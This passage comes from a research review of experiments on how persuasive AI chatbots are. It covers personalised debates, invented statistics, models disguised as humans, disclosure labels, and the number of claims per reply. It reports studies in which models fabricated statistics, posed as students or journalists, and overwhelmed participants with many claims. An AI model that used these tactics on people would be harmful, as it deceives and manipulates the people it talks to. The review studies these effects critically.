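- The opponent either received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, or received none of these.
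- The topic was one on which people's opinions were weak, moderate or strong.

The study has a 2 × 2 × 3 design, with 50 debates in each of the 12 conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side. People had four minutes to make their opening case, three to respond to their opponent and three to conclude. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the researchers instructed it to use the data "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing.

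The table shows how much the odds changed that a person ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data, against a human without it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data, against a human without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
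| Human with personal data, against a human without it | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with personal data, against GPT-4 without it | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The figure of 81.2% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people than humans did. If two opponents are equally persuasive, the odds of either one being the more persuasive are 1 to 1. Raising these odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of

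$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64.4\%$$

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human about 64% of the time. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this advantage arose because people debating personalised GPT-4 did not move towards the side they had been arguing for, as people in the other conditions tended to do.

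Only the last row of the table isolates the effect of personalisation, because both opponents are GPT-4 and only the personal data differs. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and the correct p-value is 0.07. The data are compatible with a large benefit from personalisation and with none. Summaries that cite the 81.2% figure as proof that microtargeting works are wrong, because much of that advantage could come from GPT-4 itself.

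It also isn't clear how GPT-4 used the information. Its writing style was about the same without it, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 chose different issues to raise, as in the example of government interference. That choice could have mattered more than usual in their experiment, because GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A model that writes 300 words can raise several issues, so picking the right one matters less.

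*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 76,977 participants, in which personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried giving the model people's initial opinions and written reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade each person. None of these methods added more than 1 point. The written reasons may have helped so little because people would have mentioned many of them in the conversation anyway.

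Argyle and colleagues also tested a message based on people's personal traits and beliefs, and it did no better than their generic one. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes research in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive, though the size of the effect varied by trait and subject.

Some of this disagreement may arise because "personalisation" can refer to anything from matching someone's personality to using their age, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out. A fact about someone is useful only if it affects how they think about the issue, and being 61 may have nothing to do with why the participant supports a ban. General arguments also seem to work on most kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and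 psychology, and models were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them.

### Combining personal facts with invented statistics

Personal facts might be more useful for choosing what evidence to present. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and 33 participants. Each participant debated the model four times and read two arguments, one written by a human and one by the model. The model's data on each person covered age, gender, profession, education, the country where they had lived longest, and scores from a ten-question personality test. Participants argued for their initial opinions on topics where views are less likely to be fixed, such as space tourism.

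In one kind of debate the model used this data. In another it used statistics, which it could invent if it had no real ones. In a third it used both, and in a fourth it had no special strategy.

| What the participant faced | Chance of moving towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Debate, no special strategy | 42.7% |
| Debate with statistics, including invented ones | 43.5% |
| Debate with personalisation | 34.0% |
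| Debate with both | 51.0% |
| Written argument by a human | 32.1% |
| Written argument by the model | 45.9% |

Personalisation on its own did worse than no strategy. Timm and colleagues noticed that much of the text in the personalised replies sympathised with people and restated their opinions, which left less room for facts. The statistics were often badly chosen. In one debate, the model told a supporter of climate regulation how much the rules would cost corporations, which was unlikely to worry that person.

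In one of the combined debates, the participant was a teacher who valued free expression and opposed content moderation on social media. One copy of the model suggested that she might fear censorship would harm critical thinking. A second supplied a survey figure that 62% of users think moderation leads to healthier discussion. A third wrote the reply, which said that moderation makes sure "all voices can be heard" and cited the 62%. The reply didn't mention teaching, so she would have been unlikely to notice that her profile had shaped the argument.

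The evidence that this combination works better is weak. Each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points, and the gap between the combined strategy and no strategy is roughly three people out of 33. The combined version was also the only one in which several copies of the model discussed the reply before sending it, which could explain its higher score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to make up information did not significantly increase persuasion, so the invented numbers may have added little.

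### Why finding a real flaw is not manipulation

There is stronger evidence that models change minds by answering people's arguments and reasons than by using facts such as their age or politics. The remark about pursuing weaknesses could therefore plausibly describe ordinary debate. De Wynter and Yuan's debater had instructions to challenge claims and not to get personal, so it could have seemed to know a volunteer's weak points just because it had read what they wrote. This evidence doesn't rule out a model exploiting someone's emotional vulnerabilities, which demographic data in a survey would hardly reveal.

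Pursuing a real flaw is not in itself manipulation, because the person can examine the objection and reject it if it is wrong. The participant can ask whether her nephew was restless before he got a phone. If he was, she has found a real weakness in her argument, even if the model raised the point only to win. She can then look for better evidence or become less confident. Using a relevant personal fact can be fair for the same reason. Telling a parent how a ban would affect parents gives her a reason she can weigh.

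The method becomes manipulative if the model invents a statistic to make her reason look false. A model can also mislead her by exaggerating what a real flaw proves. An undercutter removes one reason for a conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Even if the nephew's case is poor evidence, there may be good evidence for a ban. In the exchange at the start, the model told the participant that she had given up her case for a ban, when she had only made an exception for video calls. Someone who leaves such an exchange thinking "I have to be wrong" may have lost the argument fairly but concluded too much from losing it.

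## What changes when people know or believe their partner is an AI

All of de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers knew they were debating a language model, so their comments can't show whether knowing made a difference. But de Wynter and Yuan also played debates to three groups of five paid listeners and varied what the listeners knew. They turned all 51 debates into audio, 38 between a volunteer and a model and 13 between two models. Both speakers had similar male voices with a neutral American accent, so that nobody could judge them by their typing. After each debate, the listeners said whether their position had changed.

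| What the listeners knew | Said their position had changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 62.0% |
| One or both speakers were AI, but not which | 34.1% |
| Which speakers were AI | 34.9% |

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models were twice as persuasive when people did not know they were AI.

The unaware listeners mostly admired the model, calling it "more knowledgeable about the topic" and its arguments "more logical". The listeners who had to guess which speaker was the AI also praised its facts, and one thought it had won "hands down", but they could be much harsher. They called it "lame", complained that it kept "repeating the same points", or thought it sounded like someone quoting a politician. They also declared more draws. The listeners who knew which speaker was the AI mostly summarised each side's case and gave the model credit for its evidence.

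Informed listeners usually said that knowing about the AI had not affected their choice of winner. But in a debate about whether couples should have children, two listeners said this knowledge had largely determined their conclusion. One thought the AI had done a "good, albeit scary, job" of arguing for the alternatives. The other objected that the AI had failed to account for the intimacy and emotion involved.

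De Wynter and Yuan doubt the denials because the two informed groups often chose different winners (kappa = 0.37). They argue that the groups would have agreed more if knowing about the AI had not affected their choices. This is a weak argument, because the professional annotators all had the same information and agreed only slightly more. People disagree a lot about who won a debate. One listener decided that both speakers had lost because they "refer to weed as weeds", and many chose the speaker they already agreed with.

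The gap in reported changes of mind is large, but it comes from only 15 listeners. The percentages match 158, 87 and 89 out of 255 judgements, as they would if all five listeners in each group heard all 51 debates. These judgements are not independent, because a listener who tends to answer "slightly" when asked whether her position changed will probably do so for many debates. One such listener can raise her group's figure by up to 20 points, and the gap is about 28. De Wynter and Yuan also don't report assigning listeners to the groups at random.

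The figures also don't record which way people moved. A listener who heard a human debate a model may have moved towards the human's position. One listener reported changing their mind because hearing an AI argue against regulating AI was "in itself an argument" for regulation. Unaware listeners more often said that a debate had moved them, but some of them may have moved away from the model's position.

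### Arguing back less

Experiments in which people took part in the conversation themselves suggest the opposite. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an essay for general readers, describes a series that Tomaino and a colleague published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, instructed to argue against the participant's initial opinion. This design separates the effect of believing that a partner is an AI from the effect of what the partner writes.

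Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino thinks this happens because people enjoy changing someone's mind, and so prefer to argue with partners who seem open to persuasion. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. Every rebuttal requires a person to think of another reason for her own view, so if people don't bother to argue with an AI, they come up with fewer reasons. In the smartphone example, a participant who believed she was talking to another parent might insist that video calls are different and explain why. If she believed she was talking to an AI, she might let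 the point go and never work out the explanation that would have helped her keep her view.

The researchers tested this account in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants only read a message and couldn't reply. The explanation predicts all three results, which makes it fairly convincing. However, the essay gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much more persuasive the belief makes a model.

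Tomaino's result for people with a goal may explain why de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers argued back. They had come to debate, and some wanted to win. Someone who asks a chatbot for exercise advice has no such aim, so people may challenge an AI's claims less often in everyday use than in an organised debate.

### Models presented as humans

Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs used the same basic deception as Tomaino's and got different results, both from his and from each other's.

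In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. About half had described a conspiracy theory, and the rest some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI or an "expert", and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference.

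Boissin and colleagues support this with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. The model that ignored both the introduction and the tone predicted the data about 518,000 times better than the one that included them. This overstates the evidence about the introduction alone, because the larger model had six extra terms, covering the introduction, the tone, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If the six terms contributed equally, each would account for a factor of only about 9.

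The deception was also incomplete. The researchers never said that the "expert" was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who had detected the AI did not change the result. Those who suspected an AI did not change their beliefs significantly more or less than those who thought they were talking to a human.

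Boissin and colleagues also analysed what participants wrote. People who knew they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but there was no significant difference in their use of words that connect arguments. This appears to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people use fewer words like "but" and "however" with an AI. The two-round conversations may have been too short for such a difference to appear, or people may defend a conspiracy theory regardless of who challenges it.

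The later experiment, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found a clear advantage for a partner presented as human. The final sample was 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and each believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds, either openly as an AI or disguised as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the disguise believable, the researchers delayed the replies and ran the study only during office hours.

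Confidence in the theory fell by 12.9 points when the partner was labelled human and by 7.1 when it was labelled an AI, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Confidence rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about experiences with the fire department. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better, partly because people would feel less need to save face in front of a machine. Instead, participants found the AI more threatening to their self-image and to their freedom to decide for themselves. They also reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

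Part of this advantage may come from who remained in the sample. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left 182 in the human-label group. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, and the researchers could not filter the AI-label group in the same way. If the 87 had been kept and their confidence had not changed, the average drop with the human label would have been about 8.8 points, only 1.7 more than with the AI label. If their confidence had dropped as much as the AI-label group's, the gap would have been about 4 points. The human label probably helped, but by less than the reported difference.

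Ballot and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to perceived neutrality, because participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. In a statistical model, these ratings accounted for a little over 60% of the difference. But participants gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had already been persuaded may have rated their partner as more neutral for that reason.

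The writing style could have contributed too. In both groups, another copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound like a busy human, with a few mistakes and no compliments. This style could pass for a journalist's, but from an AI it may have seemed careless or rude. Ballot and colleagues consider this unlikely, because in Boissin and colleagues' experiment a human-like tone worked about equally well with either introduction.

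### Labels that tell people what they already know

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a label makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 UK adults each talk to GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six turns about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because earlier research had found people fairly easy to persuade on them. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both marking the content as AI-generated.

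Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. The researchers could rule out the label changing this rise by more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label made no meaningful difference to how manipulative people found the conversation.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond if they believed the model was human. It does show that knowing it is an AI gives little protection, since people with and without the label still moved by about 13 points. Some of that shift may not be persuasion, because the experiment had no neutral chat for comparison. A third group, which also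 learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and what its instructions were, moved about half as far.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did not weaken written messages either, although a label could matter more on a single message, since a polished paragraph might have come from anyone. Older research comparing AI and human sources had similar results. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people intended to do. For behaviour, AI did better than humans in one-way communication but not in two-way. This is roughly the reverse of Tomaino's pattern, but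 the one-way category included things like AI newscasters, which have little in common with a chatbot that argues.

### Conversations with real human partners

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) studied persuasion in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. In the main experiment, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Half then discussed the questions in an open-ended chat, either with another person or with a GPT-4 bot that had a made-up name, job and set of opinions. The others read paragraphs written by a person or a model. Everyone knew in advance whether they were dealing with a person or a model.

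| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers after a conversation | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Changed answers after reading paragraphs | 21.2% | 18.4% |

None of the differences were statistically significant, but with only 50 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either kind of partner. Havin and Kleinman also had no group that answered the questions twice without a conversation in between, so some of these changes would have happened without any persuasion. People did change their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them at the start, which suggests that the conversations had some effect.

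The study can't separate the effect of knowing the partner was an AI from the effect of what the partner said, because the human partners wrote their own messages. The bot had instructions to be assertive and give examples, while the human partners only had to cover all five topics. The bot might have argued better but lost this advantage because participants knew it was an AI. Or knowing might have had no effect, and the bot and the human partners might have argued about equally well.

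Salvi and colleagues had strangers debate without telling them whether their opponent was GPT-4 or a human, then asked them to guess. People who guessed that it was an AI had moved further towards their opponent's view. That fits Tomaino's account if they suspected an AI early and stopped resisting. But someone who has just been persuaded by a fluent, well-organised opponent may decide for that reason that it was an AI. She may also find it less embarrassing to give way to a machine, and so prefer to think it was one. Because people guessed only after the debate, their guesses can't distinguish between these explanations.

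### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what people in the comparison group believed, and in whether both groups met the same persuader.

| Study | What the comparison group believed | Same persuader in both groups? | Result for people who knew or believed it was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Wynter and Yuan | Nothing said about AI | Yes, the same recordings | Reported fewer changes of mind |
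| Tomaino | Partner was another participant | Yes | Persuaded more |
| Boissin and colleagues | Partner was an "expert" | Yes | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Partner was a student, journalist or trainee social worker | Yes | Persuaded less |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Nearly all knew it was an AI | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | Partner was human, which was true | No | No clear difference |

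Listeners can't argue back, so Tomaino's explanation gives no reason to expect them to be easier to persuade when they know the speaker is an AI. By that explanation alone, informed listeners should change their minds about as often as unaware ones, but de Wynter and Yuan's informed listeners reported far fewer changes. Knowing doesn't always make people who take part easier to persuade either, since Ballot and colleagues' participants argued with the model and shifted their views less when they knew it was an AI. No study has randomly assigned people both to listen or take part and to know or not know.

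Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source of an argument when the topic matters to them personally. Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, whereas people who distrust COVID-19 vaccines may see the subject as a matter of their own health. Boissin and colleagues' results count somewhat against a simple version of this idea, because how the partner was introduced made no clear difference for either conspiracy theories or milder beliefs. But many of those theories may have had little to do with the believer's own life. De Wynter and Yuan's debates ranged from Brexit to germs on toothbrushes, but they don't report separately for each topic how knowing that the partner was an AI affected people.

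**Sample size.** De Wynter and Yuan's listening experiment had groups of five, so chance differences between individuals could explain its whole result. Chance is less likely to explain the disagreement between Boissin's and Ballot's teams, who each had several hundred participants. It would be reasonable to ignore the listening experiment if no other study had found a model less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. Ballot and colleagues also found this, which makes the direction of the effect more plausible, even if the listening experiment's estimate of its size was wrong.

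**Being told or only suspecting.** De Wynter and Yuan's two informed groups reported nearly identical rates of change, so knowing which speaker was the AI seems to have had no effect beyond knowing that one of them was. But De Wynter and Yuan didn't ask the unaware listeners whether they suspected anything. If some did, the study wasn't comparing people who knew with people who had no idea. Ballot and colleagues excluded participants who recognized the disguised AI, so their experiment can't show how suspicion affects persuasion. Boissin and colleagues kept suspicious participants and found no clear effect of suspicion, although people who become suspicious may differ from others in many ways.

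The studies also differ in who the supposed human was, and this may matter more than the other differences. In Tomaino's account, arguing is attractive when the other person might change their mind, and a fellow participant might well do so. An "expert" may seem as fixed in their views as a machine, so people would have no more reason to argue with one than with the other. A trainee journalist or social worker might seem unusually fair. The results fit this pattern quite well, but nobody has compared the three kinds of human in one experiment. Ballot and colleagues did find that their own three disguises worked about equally well.

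People also have different ideas of what an AI is. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from Costello and colleagues' 2024 study of conspiracy believers. Some of the people who resisted the model treated it as naive. One told the model that it "can't distinguish nuance" and believed whatever it read, and another said it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues point out that someone who thinks an AI draws on all available knowledge will probably take the same reply more seriously than someone who thinks it is politically biased.

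*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who had received information suggesting that a model was politically biased rated it as less persuasive after talking to it (d = −0.31, a fairly small effect) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less. All of them knew they were talking to an AI, so the difference came from what they thought of the model.

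The word "AI" may therefore make people easier to persuade, because they are less inclined to argue, but also harder to persuade, because they are less inclined to see their partner as neutral. Neutrality hardly matters on a question like when to exercise, so the first effect would mostly prevail, but on vaccines distrust could outweigh it. This would reconcile Tomaino's results with those of Ballot and colleagues, but it is only a hypothesis. The studies also measured arguing differently. Tomaino used what people wrote, which would miss anyone who stopped arguing but silently rejected what the chatbot said, whereas Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had looked for flaws or thought of disagreements.

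## Experiments on reply speed, length and number of claims

Two of de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers complained that the model replied too fast, and one of them suspected it of using long replies to disorient them. The volunteers could report how the speed and length felt, but not whether either made the model more persuasive. Testing that requires changing how fast or how much the same model writes, which Hackenburg and colleagues did as part of their comparison between AI and human persuaders.

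### The human persuaders and the models' lead

The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals, and the fourth was about charitable giving. A program randomly assigned each arriving participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took strict turns, and a typical conversation about policy lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

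| Human persuaders in the policy studies | Number | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Members of an online research panel |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters from the same group, after using a coaching tool |
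| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers |

The experts could research their issues in advance, and they competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. Their opponents included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In the policy studies, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, because that strategy had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

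The models were more persuasive than every human group. They outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points in the main estimate, and by 6.0 points in a comparison limited to AI conversations from the same study. They outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human persuader did better than the models. In the first two studies, the models moved participants an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did.

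The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Afterwards they still trailed by 4.1 points, down from 6.0. The coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since the debaters also had more experience by then and some of the original group did not take part.

The humans probably wouldn't have closed the gap by choosing different strategies. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the participant's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were about as persuasive as the ones that relied on facts.

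A better objection is that the chat interface may exaggerate how slow people are in practice. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer.

### Making the model as slow and brief as a debater

In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to roughly the rate at which an elite debater produced text. They aimed for 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds.

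The delay was easy to impose, because software could hold back each reply for a randomly varying time. Length was harder, since models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on how long its messages had been so far:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 57 by the halfway point. The new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words. This matches the overall averages but not the lengths of individual messages, so some participants will have received noticeably longer replies than others.

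| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Words per minute | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 34 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 32 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 36 | −4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | Over 17,600 | |

With these limits, the models lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. A skill that also works in short, slow messages, such as better word choice, should have kept the models ahead, so it is unlikely to explain their lead.

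However, the experiment changed speed and length together. The possible combinations show what is missing:

| | Reply in under 1 second | Reply after about 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | Most persuasive | No data |
| About 55 words | No data | 4.2 points less persuasive |

The 4.2-point difference could come from the delay, the shorter replies or the combination, because no group received only one of these changes. Testing them separately would require one group that got 294-word replies after a 92-second wait and another that got 55-word replies at once, each compared with the unconstrained model.

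Human persuaders can't easily write longer replies without also replying more slowly. At the debaters' pace of 34 words a minute, a 294-word message would take more than eight and a half minutes. Few participants would wait that long for each reply, so people can't write as much as a model unless they prepare the text beforehand.

### How hard it is to keep up

The unconstrained models produced text more than 500 times as fast as the debaters, but participants didn't experience this difference directly. The models stopped after each reply, so participants received 294 words at a time instead of 54.

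Assuming she reads 240 words a minute, 294 words take her about 74 seconds, or 98 seconds at 180 words a minute. A debater's message takes her about 14 seconds to read at the faster speed, but she has to wait a minute and a half for it. She therefore spends most of her time with the debater waiting, rather than reading as she does with the model.

She has time to read everything. The program ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. At 240 words a minute, she could read the reply and still have over two and a half minutes to start answering. Six replies of this length come to about 1,760 words, which would take her a little over seven minutes to read. That is about half of a typical conversation, and she has to do all her thinking and typing in the rest.

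The unconstrained models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, or roughly six in each reply. A participant who writes two sentences back can answer only one or two of those six. It is therefore reasonable to call such a model "hard to keep up" with, though the amount there is to answer contributes at least as much to the difficulty as the speed of the replies. De Wynter and Yuan's debater wrote replies of a similar length, so their volunteers probably had the same problem.

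These figures apply only to text. A model that argues aloud can't deliver 294 words in a second, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that spoken persuasion may work differently.

### What participants thought of the constrained model

The limits also changed how participants rated their partner after the conversation, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Change when the AI was slow and brief |
|---|---|
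| Strength of the arguments | About −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | About −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| Human-likeness | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the models persuaded people with the amount of information they provided, so they predicted that the ratings related to information would fall most. The ratings fit that prediction. But people who have been convinced tend to rate a persuader highly on everything, as in the charity experiment, so part of the drop may be a result of weaker persuasion and not its cause. That tendency can't explain why ratings of human-likeness rose, and it doesn't easily explain why ratings of argument strength and learning fell nearly twice as much as the others.

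Participants enjoyed the conversation more when the model sent long replies immediately. The average participant therefore doesn't seem to have shared the complaint about speed, although a minority may have felt overwhelmed. Some of the difference in enjoyment could also come from the boredom of waiting a minute and a half between messages.

The constrained model was slower and briefer, but it also seemed more human, which complicates the main result. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people are easier or harder to persuade when they think their partner is human. The loss from writing slowly and briefly was larger than 4.2 points if seeming human helped the model persuade people, and smaller if it hurt.

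### Counting claims

The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains most of the lost persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, which covered different kinds of human persuaders and AI conditions, the average number of claims in a group closely predicted how persuasive the group was (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone, so differences between people and AI can't alone explain it.

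After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.9 points in favour of AI. This was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points in favour of AI to 1.1 in favour of humans. When they included the constrained models, the estimate shifted to 1.4 points in favour of humans, which was also not significant.

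The R² of 0.89 describes 13 group averages, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals, so it doesn't mean that claims account for 89% of why any one person changed her mind. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned. A debater who makes many claims may know more about the subject and argue better in other ways, which could explain part of the correlation.

Researchers often call this measure "claim density" or "information density", which is a little misleading because it is the number of claims per conversation. If conversations in both conditions lasted six turns, the unconstrained models made about 2.1 claims per 100 words and the constrained models made about 3.6. The constrained models were still less persuasive, so the total number of claims seems to matter more than the number per word.

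*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had already linked the number of claims to persuasion, using about 91,000 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned models one of eight sets of instructions. One set told the model to provide facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or begin by asking about the participant's views. A basic version told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

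The instruction to provide information shifted opinions the most, by 10.60 points, which was 27% more than the basic version's 8.34. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to draw out the participant's views were both less persuasive than the basic version. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

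The models' instructions were assigned at random, so this pattern can't be explained by talkative or open-minded participants drawing more claims out of the model. But the instructions changed more than the number of claims. A model told to tell stories, for example, makes fewer claims and also argues in a very different way.

Another part of the same research suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about a third of a point. The chosen replies must have been more persuasive for some other reason too, perhaps that their claims were more relevant.

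The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

The benefit of extra claims also seems to shrink as they accumulate. Going from 12 claims to 37 should add 7.5 points if each is worth 0.30, but the unconstrained models in the 2026 experiment were only 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained ones. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, which assumes that every doubling adds the same amount. Attributing the whole difference to claims gives

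$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6$$

points per doubling. On this estimate, going from 5 claims to 10 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

Claims may also become less reliable as models make more of them. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its earlier experiments, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to include more claims.

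### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell from their data which is right. The explanations are easier to compare using the example of the participant who wants to ban smartphones for children under six.

Each claim might give her another reason to doubt her view. Her confidence drops a little when she learns that several kinds of screen use have no known link to attention, and a little more when she learns that a ban would be hard to enforce. This would be a fairly sensible way to respond to evidence if the claims are true and don't all repeat the same point.

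**Making more claims may give a model a better chance of finding the right reason.** Most of the claims might have no effect on her, but one might happen to matter. Perhaps she doesn't care about enforcement, but her sister lives abroad and talks to the children by video. A model that makes 37 claims is more likely to mention video calls than one that makes 12. This would also help explain why giving models personal information adds so little, since a model that covers most of the common arguments can include the right one without it.

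A reader might skim the reply, notice that it contains many arguments and conclude that the case must be strong. Even weak or irrelevant claims would then help persuade her. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. So people probably aren't impressed only by a message's length, though a long list of arguments could still impress them.

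Thinking of objections helps people keep their views, and long replies that arrive at once may give them less opportunity to do it. A person might answer one of six claims in a reply, for example, and leave the rest unchallenged. This explanation comes closest to the volunteers' complaint that they couldn't keep up. However, opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and AI's effect did not fade proportionally faster than that of human persuaders over the following months.

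All four explanations could account for the diminishing benefit of extra claims, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers could better test these explanations by adding irrelevant claims to a strong argument, which should still make it more persuasive if people treat quantity as a sign of quality. They could also give people extra time to write objections after each reply. If that made long replies less persuasive, it would support the idea that people normally have too little opportunity to argue back.

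Whether this kind of persuasion is fair depends partly on which explanation applies. A person who changes her mind because she has learned several relevant things has responded to reasons, but she hasn't really weighed them if she gives in because she can't answer everything or because the list looks impressive. Both could happen in the same conversation.

### Shorter replies to conspiracy believers

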